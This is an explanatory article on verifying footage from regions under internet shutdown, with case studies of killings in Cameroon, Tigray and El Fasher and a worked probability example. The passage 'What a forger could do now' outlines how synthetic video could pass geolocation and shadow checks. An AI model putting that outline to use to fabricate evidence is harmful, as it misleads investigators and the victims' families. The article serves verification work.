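# Verifying footage from places under internet shutdown when synthetic media is cheap

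## How footage is verified and what a shutdown takes away

Open-source investigation means establishing facts from material that outsiders can obtain, such as posted video, satellite images, maps and public records. Journalists and human rights researchers depend on it most for places they cannot enter. The government or armed group that keeps them out has often also cut the internet or telephone network. A shutdown is any deliberate cut of this kind, whole or partial. In an investigation, verification means checking what a single image or clip shows, where and when someone recorded it, where the file came from, and whether anyone altered it.

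*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the yearly count by the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, up from 304 the year before. The total includes blocks on single platforms as well as full blackouts. Armed conflict triggered 125 of the shutdowns, and 70 coincided in place and time with evidence of grave abuses such as murder, torture, rape or apparent war crimes. Seventy-five were still in effect at the end of the year. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, October 2026) reported that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year.

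### The questions put to a clip

The checklists in use differ very little. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a 2019 handbook for journalists, lists five checks: whether the item is the original, who made it, and when, where and why it was made. Amnesty International's list, which the training site Advocacy Assembly reproduces, adds a search for corroborating evidence. The nearest thing to a legal standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley issued in an advance version in 2020. It groups the same questions into analysis of the source, the file and the content, and investigators are supposed to check that the three are consistent.

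Investigators first check whether the clip is an original, because a copy can mislead them about everything else. They usually take still frames from the video and run a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures in a large index. This often turns up an earlier, dated posting of an old clip that is being passed off as new. The search cannot prove that a clip is new. As OHCHR points out, a file may have travelled through emails or private messaging groups before anyone posted it, so an investigator can claim only to have the first copy found online.

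The source of a video is the person who filmed it, who may not be the person who posted it. Investigators read the account's other posts for signs that the uploader is actually in the country and, where it is safe, write to the uploader to ask for the original file. Cameras store the time, the device and sometimes the coordinates in the file, but almost all social media platforms strip this metadata on upload. Platforms also re-encode video, which can destroy evidence. In *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, a 2026 survey of the field in the Columbia Journalism Review, Malachy Browne of the New York Times explained that a changed frame rate can make an analyst miss a detonation.

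Investigators work out where footage was filmed through geolocation, which means matching visible features, such as a ridge line, a phone mast or an oddly shaped roof, to maps, satellite images or other pictures. Several matching features are much stronger evidence than one. The method is less reliable when the reference images are out of date, which in a war can happen in minutes.

Chronolocation is the work of establishing when footage was filmed. Once the place and date are known, investigators can work out the time of day from shadows, using free tools such as SunCalc to calculate the sun's angle. Weather records can rule out days that don't match the footage, and a building still standing in it can rule out dates after the building was destroyed. A post's timestamp gives only the latest time the clip could have been filmed, since people repost clips years after the event.

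Generative AI has most changed the question of whether footage has been altered. Investigators check whether reflections, shadows and lettering look right, and they may run a detector, software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made or altered it. Detectors make enough mistakes that careful users treat the score only as a lead. Some capture apps also sign a file cryptographically as the phone records it, so that later changes can be detected. The hardest case, according to the verification trainer Henk van Ess in CJR, is a photograph that is 99 percent real, such as a genuine picture of an atrocity in which someone has changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform. The place, weather and shadows would all check out, but the badge would misidentify the perpetrator.

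The last step is corroboration, meaning support from a second source that does not depend on the first. Investigators who have several clips of one event can line them up on a single timeline. In 2026, journalists at the Minnesota Star Tribune synchronised bystander videos of two killings by federal officers in Minneapolis by matching the spikes that each gunshot left in the audio. Alex Mahadevan described their method in a how-to guide republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The team dropped a claim that one officer had left the scene, because they lost sight of him for a few frames between clips.

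Verification does not give certainty, and it cannot answer some questions. After an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli Arab Hospital on 17 October 2023, several respected teams studied the footage and reached contradictory conclusions about who was responsible. The videos showed the fire and the casualties, but not who had caused the blast.

### Who does the checking

The field grew out of the Arab Spring. Storyful, a Dublin company, began sorting protest videos for newsrooms in late 2010 and early 2011, according to Malachy Browne, who worked there (Reuters Institute, *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*). Small independent groups such as Bellingcat, Forensic Architecture and Airwars developed many of the methods. Large newsrooms then built their own teams, including BBC Verify, which dates from May 2023. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also employ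 specialists. The least visible work is done by archives such as Mnemonic, which grew from the Syrian Archive and collects and preserves posts as well as verifying them. A post that nobody has saved can vanish before anyone checks it.

### What a shutdown removes

Nearly every check above depends on a supply of clips. Alison Killing, who reports on visual investigations for the Financial Times, told CJR that Syria and Ukraine produced large volumes of material on single incidents, while in Iran and Gaza the amount "just dropped dramatically", leaving less chance to compare clips. Killing attributes part of the drop to people having learned how video can be used against someone who wants to commit abuses.

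Iran in January 2026 is the best-described case. On 8 January, after 12 days of protest, the authorities cut almost all internet and telephone access. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said in GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran’s Protest Crackdown* that the flow of videos almost stopped completely, and that dating the few that arrived became very difficult. Until then the team had tracked new clips daily, so it could infer that a clip nobody had seen the day before was probably recent. After the shutdown it could no longer do this. For example, three videos of bodies at a forensic centre near Tehran had captions dating them to 10 January, but an activist abroad shared them only late on 14 January, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026). The upload time narrows the filming date only to a window of days, and any more precise date depends on the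 caption or on what is visible in the picture.

A shutdown also cuts off contact with people on the ground. In the Reuters Institute's *How to cover a country cut out from the Internet?*, the exiled journalist Omid Rezaee described having a large network of sources across Iran but no way to reach them. In the first days of the shutdown, Rezaee and other exiles had no independent information and relied on state media, which they knew was unreliable. Reporters inside the country risked interrogation and arrest.

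Human Rights Watch (2026) documented security forces going to homes, searching phones and arresting people they suspected of uploading videos. Its researchers had geolocated one important clip to a major road in a small town, then noticed that it had clearly been filmed from an apartment building, so they published without naming the town. That was surely right, but outsiders cannot repeat a geolocation without knowing the place, so they have to take the finding on trust.

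During a shutdown, those who still have internet access keep publishing. In *Iran's internet blackout as media event*, an openly partisan essay, Almasi argued that state broadcasters and well-funded exile networks dominated because both had uninterrupted access while most Iranians had none. That explanation can hold even if one disagrees with some of Almasi's judgments about particular commentators. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that AI-generated videos and recycled footage were also filling the gap left by Iranians who were offline, less than a week into the blackout.

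### What still gets out

Some footage gets out despite a shutdown. In Iran, some people got back online for half an hour to an hour at a time and sent what had accumulated on their phones. A small minority had terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX. In CJR's *Shayan Sardarizadeh on Identifying the Victims of Iran’s Deadly Protest Crackdown* (2026), Sardarizadeh said that almost all the footage to emerge after 8 January came through these terminals. Owners kept moving the dishes because agents were reportedly searching houses for them, and possession can mean about two years in prison. Authorities elsewhere have also targeted satellite internet. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 cuts to it in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024.

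Travellers also carry footage across the border on their phones. Zamaneh Media, an Iranian outlet in Amsterdam, received footage this way, and Rezaee considered going to Istanbul airport to talk to arriving passengers. Sources also leak files to newsrooms they trust, which is how the BBC obtained photographs from a Tehran mortuary.

Some footage also comes from perpetrators. In 2025, killers in El Fasher, Sudan, filmed themselves. The intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards published videos of people it had arrested for filming air strikes from their windows, including coerced confessions. It meant the videos as a warning, but they are also evidence of the arrests.

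The footage that gets out by these routes is a skewed sample. It over-represents people who could afford a terminal, towns near a border, and scenes that an armed group wanted the world to see. A clip can establish that something happened in one place, but it is a poor guide to how often the same thing happened elsewhere.

### Cheap synthetic video and the liar's dividend

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a generative AI model has wholly or largely produced. In 2018, a New York Times reporter gave face-swapping software 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of an actor to put his face on the actor's body, and the result was only semi-realistic. By early 2026, Mahadevan could make a convincing doorbell-camera video of a masked attacker in a few minutes with Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since shut down.

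Sardarizadeh puts the turning point at the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, calling it the first major conflict in which AI produced more of the misinformation than older methods did. By then, Sardarizadeh told GIJN, realistic generators were often free or cheap. During the January 2026 protests, however, BBC Verify's main problem was still old or unrelated video, posted by people chasing clicks. The team also saw a lot of AI-enhanced footage, meaning real recordings that someone had sharpened or dramatised with AI, which can add details that were never there.

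Fakes also help wrongdoers dismiss real evidence, because everyone knows that fakes exist. The law professors Chesney and Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, a paper first posted in July 2018, before generators were cheap. *Deep Fakes* argues that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger, since people who have learned to doubt video will doubt genuine video too. Imogen Piper, who does visual forensics at the Washington Post, has come to much the same view from practice, and worries less about exposing synthetic clips than about "how we prove to people that something is real".

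### What a clip is worth as evidence

A small calculation shows how cheap fakes and shutdowns each weaken a clip. Every number in it is invented. Start with even odds, 1 to 1, that a killing took place in some town. A clip of the killing then surfaces. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the killing happened ÷ chance of it if the killing did not happen)

Suppose a clip appears to show a killing that we would otherwise think 50% likely to have happened. When fakes are hard to make, such a clip would surface with probability 0.6 if the killing happened and 0.03 if it did not. The clip is therefore 20 times as likely to surface if the killing happened, and seeing it raises our belief to about 95%. If anyone can make a fake in minutes, so that 0.03 becomes 0.3, the clip is only twice as likely to surface if the killing happened, and our belief rises to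 only 67%. Even an identical file is now weaker evidence, because clips like it would surface quite often without a killing.

Verification mainly lowers the second number, the chance of seeing such a clip if the killing did not happen. If genuine clips pass a set of checks nine times in ten and fakes pass one time in ten, the chance of seeing a clip that has passed is 0.54 if the killing happened (0.6 × 0.9) and 0.03 if it did not (0.3 × 0.1). The ratio is 18, which brings belief that the killing happened back to about 95%. People who exploit the liar's dividend by dismissing a verified clip as AI want the audience to keep using 0.3 after the checks have lowered it to 0.03.

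The other remedy is a second clip of the same event, shot from a different street by somebody with no link to the first uploader. The chance of such a clip appearing might be 0.6 if the killing happened, but only 0.05 if it did not, because a stranger would have had to invent the same scene separately. The second clip is therefore 12 times as likely if the killing happened. With the unchecked clip alone, belief was 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. The second clip raises the odds to 24 to 1, or 96%.

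All of that depends on the clips being filmed separately. A repost of the first clip, whether cropped, mirrored or given a new caption, is about as likely to appear if the original is real as if it is fake. Its ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand reposts leave belief at 67%. Coordinated fakes add little more. Someone who has generated one angle can easily generate a second, so if the first clip is fake and its maker wants it to look corroborated, the chance of a matching one might be 0.5. The ratio is then 1.2, and belief rises only to 71%. This is why investigators spend so long establishing who filmed what and how each file was shared, and why OHCHR warns against circular reporting, in which several accounts seem to support each other but all come from one source.

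A shutdown lowers the first number, the chance that a genuine clip gets out. Suppose it falls to 0.1, while fakers, who may be in another country, still produce a clip with probability 0.3 whether or not the killing happened. If the killing happened, the chance of seeing at least one clip is 0.37 (1 − 0.9 × 0.7); if it did not, the chance is 0.3. An unchecked clip now raises belief from 50% to only about 55%. A second independent clip would still be strong evidence, but it is much less likely to arrive.

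The same arithmetic applies when no clip appears. Suppose a killing on a busy street in a connected city would produce a clip with probability 0.95, and the probability of a false clip is back at the original 0.03. The chance of seeing no clip is then 0.05 if the killing happened and 0.97 if it did not, so seeing none lowers belief that it happened from 50% to about 5%. People in that city who ask "where is the video?" are reasoning soundly. If a shutdown reduces the chance of any clip to 0.1, the chance of seeing none is 0.9 if the killing happened and still 0.97 if it did not, so belief falls only from 50% to 48%.

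Even that may overstate the silence's value as evidence, because whoever ordered the shutdown chose its timing. If shutdowns are more common when killings are planned or under way, a shutdown is itself some evidence of a killing. People who live under shutdowns already reason this way. In January 2025, the Myanmar junta cut phones and internet in Tamu township during air strikes on nearby towns. An aid worker quoted by Rosson and Anthonio explained that residents watch their phone signal and go to the underground shelters the moment it drops.

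## Cameroon 2018 and Tigray 2021: killings verified before synthetic video was cheap

Two killings, one in Cameroon and one in Ethiopia, show what investigators could establish from a few clips before video generators were good or cheap. In both cases soldiers filmed the killing, and the investigators worked from abroad.

### One clip from northern Cameroon

The Cameroon video appeared online on 10 July 2018. It shows soldiers marching two women down a dirt road with two young children, one of them a baby tied to a woman's back. The soldiers accuse the women of belonging to the Islamist group Boko Haram, then blindfold and shoot the captives. People online disagreed about whether the place was Cameroon or Mali, and whether the gunmen were soldiers or Boko Haram fighters in disguise, according to Amnesty International's *Digitally dissecting atrocities* (2018).

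On 12 July Cameroon's communications minister called the video "fake news". The government made three claims specific enough to check: that the video came from Mali, that soldiers in that part of Cameroon did not wear such uniforms, and that the army did not carry such rifles.

Amnesty International replied the same day. In *Cameroon* (2018), its analysts matched the terraced fields, rocks and low shrubs in the video to the Mayo Tsanaga area of the Far North region. They also noticed that the man filming calls one soldier "Cobra" and another, a master corporal, "Tchotcho". They could not yet date the video.

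BBC Africa Eye, the broadcaster's African investigations unit, spent about three months on the rest, with help from volunteers it had found on Twitter. According to Poynter (2018), the team started with the ridge line behind the road and was searching for it on Google Earth when it received a tip to look near Zelevet, a small town close to the Nigerian border. Comparing one valley with a video is far easier than searching a whole country. The ridge matched, and so did trees, roads and buildings in satellite images.

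Those images also gave a rough date. A building in the video has walls around it that nobody had yet built in November 2014, as CJR (2018) explained, and the demolition of another building around February 2016 set the other limit. Shadows narrowed the range. A person's height divided by the length of the shadow is the tangent of the sun's elevation, and the shadow points directly away from the sun. With the latitude known, these two angles give the sun's declination, which is how far north or south of the equator it stands that day:

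sin(declination) = sin(latitude) × sin(elevation) + cos(latitude) × cos(elevation) × cos(bearing of the sun from north)

The BBC dated the killings to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The sun's declination is between about 0 and 6 degrees north during those dates and again from about 7 to 23 September, every year, so shadows alone could not establish the date. The BBC used the buildings to identify the year, and ruled out September because a footpath showed up in satellite images only in the dry season.

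Linking the men to the army was less straightforward. Amnesty identified the murder weapon as a Galil, a rifle so rare in the region that only a small part of Cameroon's army carried it. The BBC later identified it as a Serbian Zastava M21, which some Cameroonian troops also carry. If the BBC was right, Amnesty misidentified the rifle but was still correct about the army. The uniforms were easier to match, since soldiers serving in the region had posted photographs of themselves on Facebook in the same camouflage. To identify the men by name, the BBC searched Facebook and compared the results with the government's list of suspects.

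That list existed because the government had already changed its story. On 10 August, when a second execution video surfaced, the government announced that it had arrested seven soldiers over the Zelevet killings. The BBC's film, *Anatomy of a Killing*, came out on 24 September, so it cannot have caused the reversal, as CJR pointed out. The minister later acknowledged in an interview that Cameroonian soldiers had done the killing, according to an update to BBC's *Cameroon*.

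A military court sentenced four of the seven to ten years in September 2020. Stopblablacam's *Zeleved summary execution* (2020) lists them: three men convicted of murder, whose names match those the BBC had published, and a captain convicted of complicity. The court acquitted two. The seventh man got two years for filming the killing and sharing the footage, according to BBC's *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*. His sentence probably discourages other soldiers from sharing such footage.

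The trial took place behind closed doors. A lawyer who had seen the case file told Human Rights Watch (2020) that nobody knew which evidence the judges had taken into account, so we cannot tell whether the open-source work helped to convict anyone. The case did not stop the government from initially denying any crime after soldiers and allied militiamen killed 21 civilians at Ngarbuh in February 2020, though it later admitted some responsibility. A court passed sentences of five to ten years only in February 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026) complained that prosecutors never tried to establish who had ordered the killings.

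### Five clips from Tigray

In November 2020, war began between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), until then the ruling party of the Tigray region. The government restricted journalists' access, and telephone and internet services were often cut. In early March 2021, Tigrai Media House, a pro-Tigray channel based in the United States, broadcast five clips in which uniformed men lead unarmed men to the edge of a cliff, shoot them and throw the bodies over.

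The origin of the clips was a weak point. According to CNN's *‘Two bullets is enough’*, the channel said a soldier involved in the killing had filmed them, and that it had paid him so he could flee. It received compressed copies over WhatsApp. CNN never saw the original files, could not reach the soldier and could not rule out selective editing. Because the broadcaster was partisan, its source was paid and there was no metadata, verification had to rely on what was visible in the clips and on people who knew the victims.

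Two teams published their analyses on 1 April: BBC Africa Eye with the investigative groups Bellingcat and Newsy, and CNN with Amnesty. Working separately guarded against mistakes in the analysis, but both teams had the same clips, so their agreement did not help show that the clips were genuine.

The first people to post the footage had named the town of Mahbere Dego. The area has many cliffs, and shadows helped investigators choose among them. Analysts noted in Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) that the shadows were much longer than the men were tall and disappeared at dusk in the later clips, so the killing happened late in the day. When a shadow is twice a man's height, the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon, which at that latitude in mid-January occurs about three and a half hours after solar noon. Throughout the war's first four months,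 the low afternoon sun there stood between southwest and west, so the shadows ran roughly northeast. The BBC-led team used that direction to work out that the escarpment ran north to south, then laid the ridge line from the video over a topographical map and found what it called an exact match. A dry riverbed and the pattern of trees also matched, according to the BBC's *Evidence suggests Ethiopian military carried out massacre in Tigray*.

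Amnesty's analysts had found a likely spot but did not trust Google Earth's model of the ground. The model contained no detail finer than about 65 to 85 metres there, and they assumed that its heights could be wrong by 5.6 metres. An error of that size hardly matters for a skyline 5 kilometres away, because it changes the skyline's apparent height by less than a tenth of a degree. For a ledge 20 metres from the camera, the change is nearly 16 degrees, enough to make a true match look false.

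So they exported the terrain into Blender, a 3D modelling program, and laid a sharper satellite photograph over it. They reconstructed the camera's movement from the footage and estimated its focal length. They then placed a virtual camera where a gully-like notch in the hillside lined up with one frame, and tested whether the model also matched other frames. A curved path, a patch of greenery and the mountain profile matched, though the outline of the notch was still slightly off. They added model bushes wherever the satellite photograph showed dark specks, and these matched the bushes in the clips as the camera moved. The ground near the camera differed from Google's model by about 2 metres, well within the margin.

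Even so, the two teams' locations are about 250 metres apart. Neighbouring spots are hard to tell apart by their skylines, because moving 250 metres shifts a ridge 5 kilometres away by less than 3 degrees. Amnesty thought the slope at the other team's location looked too steep, but acknowledged that Google's model might be unusually inaccurate there. The difference does not affect the finding that the men died on this escarpment, though it would matter more to somebody looking for graves. Amnesty reported a wider margin of error for the fifth clip, which shows the captives at a different spot.

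Shadows could not show which month the Tigray video was filmed in, because the sun's declination barely changes around the December solstice. In late March it changes by about 0.4 degrees a day, which is why the Cameroon window was only about two weeks wide. The same precision applied to 15 January would give a window from mid-November to late January. The date came from relatives instead. A man whom CNN called Dawit had last seen his brother on 15 January, the day soldiers went from door to door taking young men, and he recognised his brother's clothes in the video. Residents who spoke to the BBC also said January.

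The uniforms had Ethiopian flag patches and "Ethiopian Army" stitching, and the men wearing them spoke Amharic, the country's main official language. This suggested that they were Ethiopian soldiers but did not prove it, since anyone can put on a uniform and the government said the war had begun with an attack on one of its army bases. The BBC said it could not confirm who the gunmen were. Residents' accounts of soldiers taking the victims away made the identification much stronger, as did a longer clip described that June in *New video of Ethiopia massacre shows soldiers passing phone around* (Mezzofiore, Polglase and colleagues, 2021). In the clip, the man filming swaps his phone for a gun, shoots, and takes the phone back. A voice calls him "Fafi", and he gives his brigade and division.

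The best evidence came the same month, when the soldiers left the area and families could search the ridge. They found bones, bullet casings and burnt identity cards, including one that belonged to Dawit's brother. CNN geolocated the video of the casings to the massacre site. Two townspeople said they had collected the cards of 36 dead and that 37 people were still missing. The total of 73 matches the number of men a resident told the BBC in April the army had taken away. From the clips alone, CNN could establish only "at least 11" deaths and the BBC "at least 15".

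### Denial without generative AI

The day after the investigations appeared, the Ethiopian prime minister's office told CNN that "social media posts and claims cannot be taken as evidence," whether or not Western media reported them. Unlike the Cameroonian minister's claims about Mali and rifles, this response cannot be tested, because the office identified no fault in the footage. The government also said Tigray was open to independent investigators, though relatives could not reach the ridge at the time because of the soldiers. According to Amnesty, the army called the videos a fabrication.

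The Ethiopian Embassy in the UK's *Statement on the Alleged Massacre in Mahbere Dego, Tigray* (2021) was milder. It condemned violence against civilians, said no soldier was above the law and asked people not to speculate while investigations continued. Both statements pointed to a joint inquiry by the UN human rights office and Ethiopia's state-appointed human rights commission. According to New Lines Magazine, the inquiry did not investigate the massacre or cite it in its report. The Center for Justice and Accountability, a legal group that supports victims of atrocities, found that no high-level perpetrator in the conflict as a whole had yet stood trial.

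Ethiopia rejected video for being on social media. Eritrea, whose troops fought alongside Ethiopia's, objected to testimony that had no video to support it. DFRLab's *Eritrean report uses fact-checking tropes to dismiss evidence as “disinformation”* (2021) notes that Eritrea, in a 72-page report that year, asked why journalists relied on "anonymous hearsay" instead of photographs and video, while acknowledging the communications blackout.

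Their supporters made the same argument online. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Dueling Information Campaigns* (2021) describes organised efforts to discredit Tigrayan activists by presenting the violence as invented or exaggerated. Good Authority published an analysis of more than 500,000 tweets from the war's first months, which found that both sides readily accused each other of lying, although actual disinformation made up a surprisingly small share. The liar's dividend therefore existed well before fakes were common.

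Some opponents forged material to ruin the people who documented abuses. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) quote a prominent Tigrayan human rights defender whom they call Almaz. "They would edit pictures and videos and try to fabricate evidence," she said of her attackers in 2024. Ordinary editing is enough for this, and a doctored picture that discredits a witness also casts doubt on every genuine clip she has passed on.

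### What a forger could do now

The evidence that tied the gunmen to an army would be the easiest to fake today. A forger could generate a camouflage pattern, a flag patch, a rifle and a voice naming a brigade, or edit them into a real clip. Fiorella, who worked on Mahbere Dego for Bellingcat, said in late 2025 that synthetic images can be indistinguishable from photographs at first glance, but that geolocation and chronolocation still work.

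Faking a real place is harder. Without added constraints, video models tend to change the scene as a clip goes on. *GeoSCope* (Kästingschäfer, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes driving simulators that alter the road layout and surrounding structures in this way. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) lists broken perspective among the common flaws of generated video. Such errors are more likely to show when there are several clips of the same hillside from different angles.

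But researchers are fixing this for reasons unrelated to forgery. *CityRAG* (2026), trained on 5.5 million Street View panoramas from ten cities, generates minutes of video that follow a city's real streets in any weather the user chooses. *Map2Video* (2025) lets filmmakers place generated characters in real street-view locations and keep the setting consistent across shots. GeoSCope needs only one recording of a route to generate video that stays consistent with the real scene, including from camera paths nobody filmed. Matching a clip to a well-photographed street is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2018.

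A ridge that nobody has photographed is still hard for a forger who has never been there to fake, but the army that occupies it can record the terrain whenever it likes. In a shutdown, that army may also have the most to gain from planting a fake that investigators later expose. Forgery of places in war has already begun. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* covers a video that the research project GeoConfirmed believes is the first made with AI to simulate the capture of territory in Ukraine.

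A distant forger could also start from public elevation data and satellite photographs, as Amnesty did, and use SunCalc to get the shadows right for any chosen afternoon. A skyline built this way might well pass. The foreground would probably be wrong, because the public model of that cliff is too coarse to show its rocks and edges, though a careful forger could copy the bushes from the satellite picture, as Amnesty's analysts did. Fakes made in a hurry will fail these tests, but a patient and well-equipped forger could now pass them.

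In June, families found bones and identity cards on the Tigray hillside whose location the two teams had published in April. If the clips had been synthetic, there would have been no reason for human remains to be there. In the Cameroon case, the arrest of real soldiers shown in the video provided a comparable outside check. But the arrests came a month after the video appeared, and the hillside search came more than three months after the clips appeared. Both checks also depended on the side responsible for the killings, which made arrests in Cameroon and withdrew in Tigray.

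In May 2025, Facebook posts passed off the Mahbere Dego footage as recent killings in Amhara, a neighbouring region. Fact-checkers, whose article Ethiopanorama reposted, showed that the claim was false by matching the posts to screenshots Bellingcat had published four years earlier.

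## El Fasher, Sudan, 2025: satellite images and the killers' own videos

Investigators had dozens of clips from El Fasher within a week because the killers posted them, compared with a handful from Cameroon and Tigray. El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur in western Sudan, was the army's last stronghold in the Darfur region. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of Darfur's Janjaweed militias, have been at war with the army since April 2023. They besieged the city for about 18 months and built a sand berm and trench around it to stop people leaving. The army began to pull out on 25 October 2025, and the RSF took the army's headquarters in the city early the next morning.

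Internet connections in the city went down during the takeover. According to the UN fact-finding mission for the Sudan (2026), that left only Starlink, which the RSF controlled and monitored. Residents had little chance of sending out footage, while fighters could post freely. The BBC's *'Our job is only killing'* describes months of near silence from the city, followed by videos of atrocities within hours of the army's collapse. The other main evidence came from commercial satellites, which the shutdown did not affect.

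### From pixels to a finding

The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health has monitored the war by satellite since it began. On 27 October it reported clusters of objects in the streets of El Fasher that were "consistent with the size range of adult human bodies" and absent from earlier images, according to the BBC's *New videos show executions after militia takes key Sudan city*.

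An object's size is weak evidence that it is a body. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, so an adult lying on the ground is about six pixels long and one or two wide, and a sack or a rolled carpet would look much the same. Comparing the image with earlier ones rules out anything that was already there, such as a rock or a low wall. The lab also looked for reddish ground beside the objects. CounterVortex's *Sudan* explains that the lab also checked whether the ground later changed colour, as blood would when it dried.

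The RSF's destruction of evidence also made it easier to tell what the objects at the suspected killing sites had been, because debris mostly stays where it is. Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reports that in images from the following weeks, the objects disappeared, burned or gave way to disturbed earth, while the debris did not.

To work out who was responsible, the analysts looked at who controlled the area. They found vehicles of a kind the RSF used near at least 31 of the clusters. Some streets had vehicles at both ends, which the analysts took as a sign that fighters were going from house to house. This evidence is circumstantial, but the RSF controlled the whole city from 27 October.

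By 28 November the lab had identified at least 150 clusters consistent with human remains, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). Of these, 52 were in Daraja Oula, the neighbourhood where many of the remaining civilians had taken shelter, and 83 were outside the city, according to ScheerPost (2025). Nearly 60 clusters had vanished within a month, according to The New Arab's *RSF destroying evidence of atrocities in Sudan*, and eight patches of disturbed earth did not look like civilian burials. The lab knew what civilian burials there looked like because, before the city fell, it had counted 190 new graves at Al Rahma Cemetery in under six weeks, as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025) reported.

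The lab concluded with a "high degree of confidence" that the RSF had carried out large-scale and systematic mass killings, but used the weaker phrase "consistent with" for each cluster. Both can be right, because a few clusters could turn out to be piles of clothing without affecting the overall conclusion. A flaw in the method, however, would affect every cluster.

Satellite images cannot show who the dead were, whether they were civilians or soldiers, or who shot them. A cluster may contain one body or many, so the count of 150 clusters does not give the number of deaths. The images also miss bodies removed between two satellite passes and most killings indoors. The BBC said it could not independently confirm Yale's findings in the streets without footage from the ground. The method also depends on companies selling the images, which they were not always willing to do in 2026.

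The former children's hospital is the best check on the method, because survivors later described what happened there. BBC Verify measured white shapes in its courtyard on 30 October at 1.6 to 2 metres long, about the size of a body in a burial shroud. In images from 1 to 3 November, the Yale lab found objects consistent with bodies, and newly dug earth to the east of the building. Survivors told the UN fact-finding mission for the Sudan that the RSF had detained them in the hospital, that they heard a mass shooting on 27 October, and that their captors later made them bury dozens of bodies. Yale had published its findings by then, so witnesses could have heard of them, but satellite images could not have shown the shooting or that the burials were forced.

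### Locating the fighters' videos

Most of the videos showed sand and scrub. Only one of the execution videos that BBC Verify first examined was easy to place, because it showed the inside of a university building. Many accounts had captioned it as the Saudi Hospital, where the World Health Organization reported that 460 people had died. The Centre for Information Resilience, a London-based non-profit, matched the building to the Faculty of Medical Laboratory Science at El Fasher University in *Atrocities in El Fasher, North Darfur* (2025). The video was therefore not evidence of the hospital killings, but the correction did not disprove them, and survivors later described killings at both places.

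The Centre for Information Resilience's second report, *El Fasher* (2026), explains how its analysts located the clips filmed in open country. About 12 kilometres northwest of the army headquarters, the RSF destroyed a group of vehicles that had tried to get through the berm on the morning of 27 October. The analysts joined video frames into a panorama and matched the pattern of bushes to satellite images. They then used PeakVisor, a program that draws the skyline visible from any point, to match peaks on the horizon to the mountain Jebel Wana.

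A man in one of the clips gives the date as Monday 27 October, and the analysts compared a tree with its shadow to estimate the time at about 07:09. This method is very precise just after sunrise because shadows shorten quickly. On that date, a tree's shadow there is about 17 times as long as the tree is tall at 06:30, but only about three times as long at 07:30.

They also recognised individual vehicles. A Land Cruiser with widened wheels and a raised air intake appears in footage of the fighting and again, burnt out, in footage of the aftermath. The wrecks lie in almost the same positions in the videos and satellite images. Some of the aftermath videos went online on 27 October, three days before the detailed satellite image the analysts used, so an outside forger could not have copied the scene from that image.

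Footage of large groups of captives was harder to verify. In November the centre thought that men filmed walking along a road might be the same men shown sitting under guard in other clips, but could not confirm it. By February it had matched clothing, belongings and faces across 15 videos from three places along the route from El Fasher to the town of Gurnei. At least 600 captives are visible, and the centre estimated that there were more than 700. It dated one clip using vehicle tracks that appeared between satellite images of 25 and 30 October, and a voice mentioning Sunday, which was the 26th.

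A team from Lighthouse Reports, Sky News and Sudan War Monitor also followed the same captives from clip to clip by their clothes. The centre could not determine what happened to the men, whereas Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of El Fasher* states that the RSF later killed hundreds of them. Lighthouse had sources on the ground and inside the RSF, which may explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check those sources as they can check the videos.

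### Identifying Abu Lulu

A man with long hair, a beard and a pale scarf appears repeatedly in the execution videos. In one, a fighter calls him Abu Lulu. Middle East Eye matched his appearance to Brigadier-General Al-Fatih Abdallah Idris, an RSF officer who uses that name. He was not hard to identify because he had built up a public following, and a TikTok account attributed to him had 144,300 followers. The RSF had already promised in August to investigate him over the killing of a captive.

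BBC Verify and the centre confirmed that one video of him among bodies was filmed northwest of the city. BBC Verify's reverse image searches found no copies of the clips from before that weekend, so they were probably not recycled.

The centre eventually collected ten videos of fighters shooting unarmed men in civilian clothes, and verified six. Five of the ten were filmed near the berm and show fighters shooting 16 men in all. Abu Lulu takes part in four of those five.

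Three unverified clips also showed fighters who appeared in the centre's verified videos of the army headquarters, and the centre took this as support for the clips' authenticity. Recognising the same fighters is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a forger can now put a known face into a new scene. A match between a clip and satellite images taken later is much harder to fake.

The dead at the berm were probably not all civilians. A satellite image from 26 October shows about 31 vehicles gathered near the airport, close to the number of burnt wrecks at the berm the next day. The centre thinks the vehicles belonged to the Joint Forces, armed groups allied with the army, possibly travelling with civilians. More than 100 bodies are visible. Most are in civilian clothes and several are women, but there were burnt weapons among the vehicles. This matters less for the execution videos,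 because killing a captured or wounded fighter is also a war crime.

### What the RSF replied

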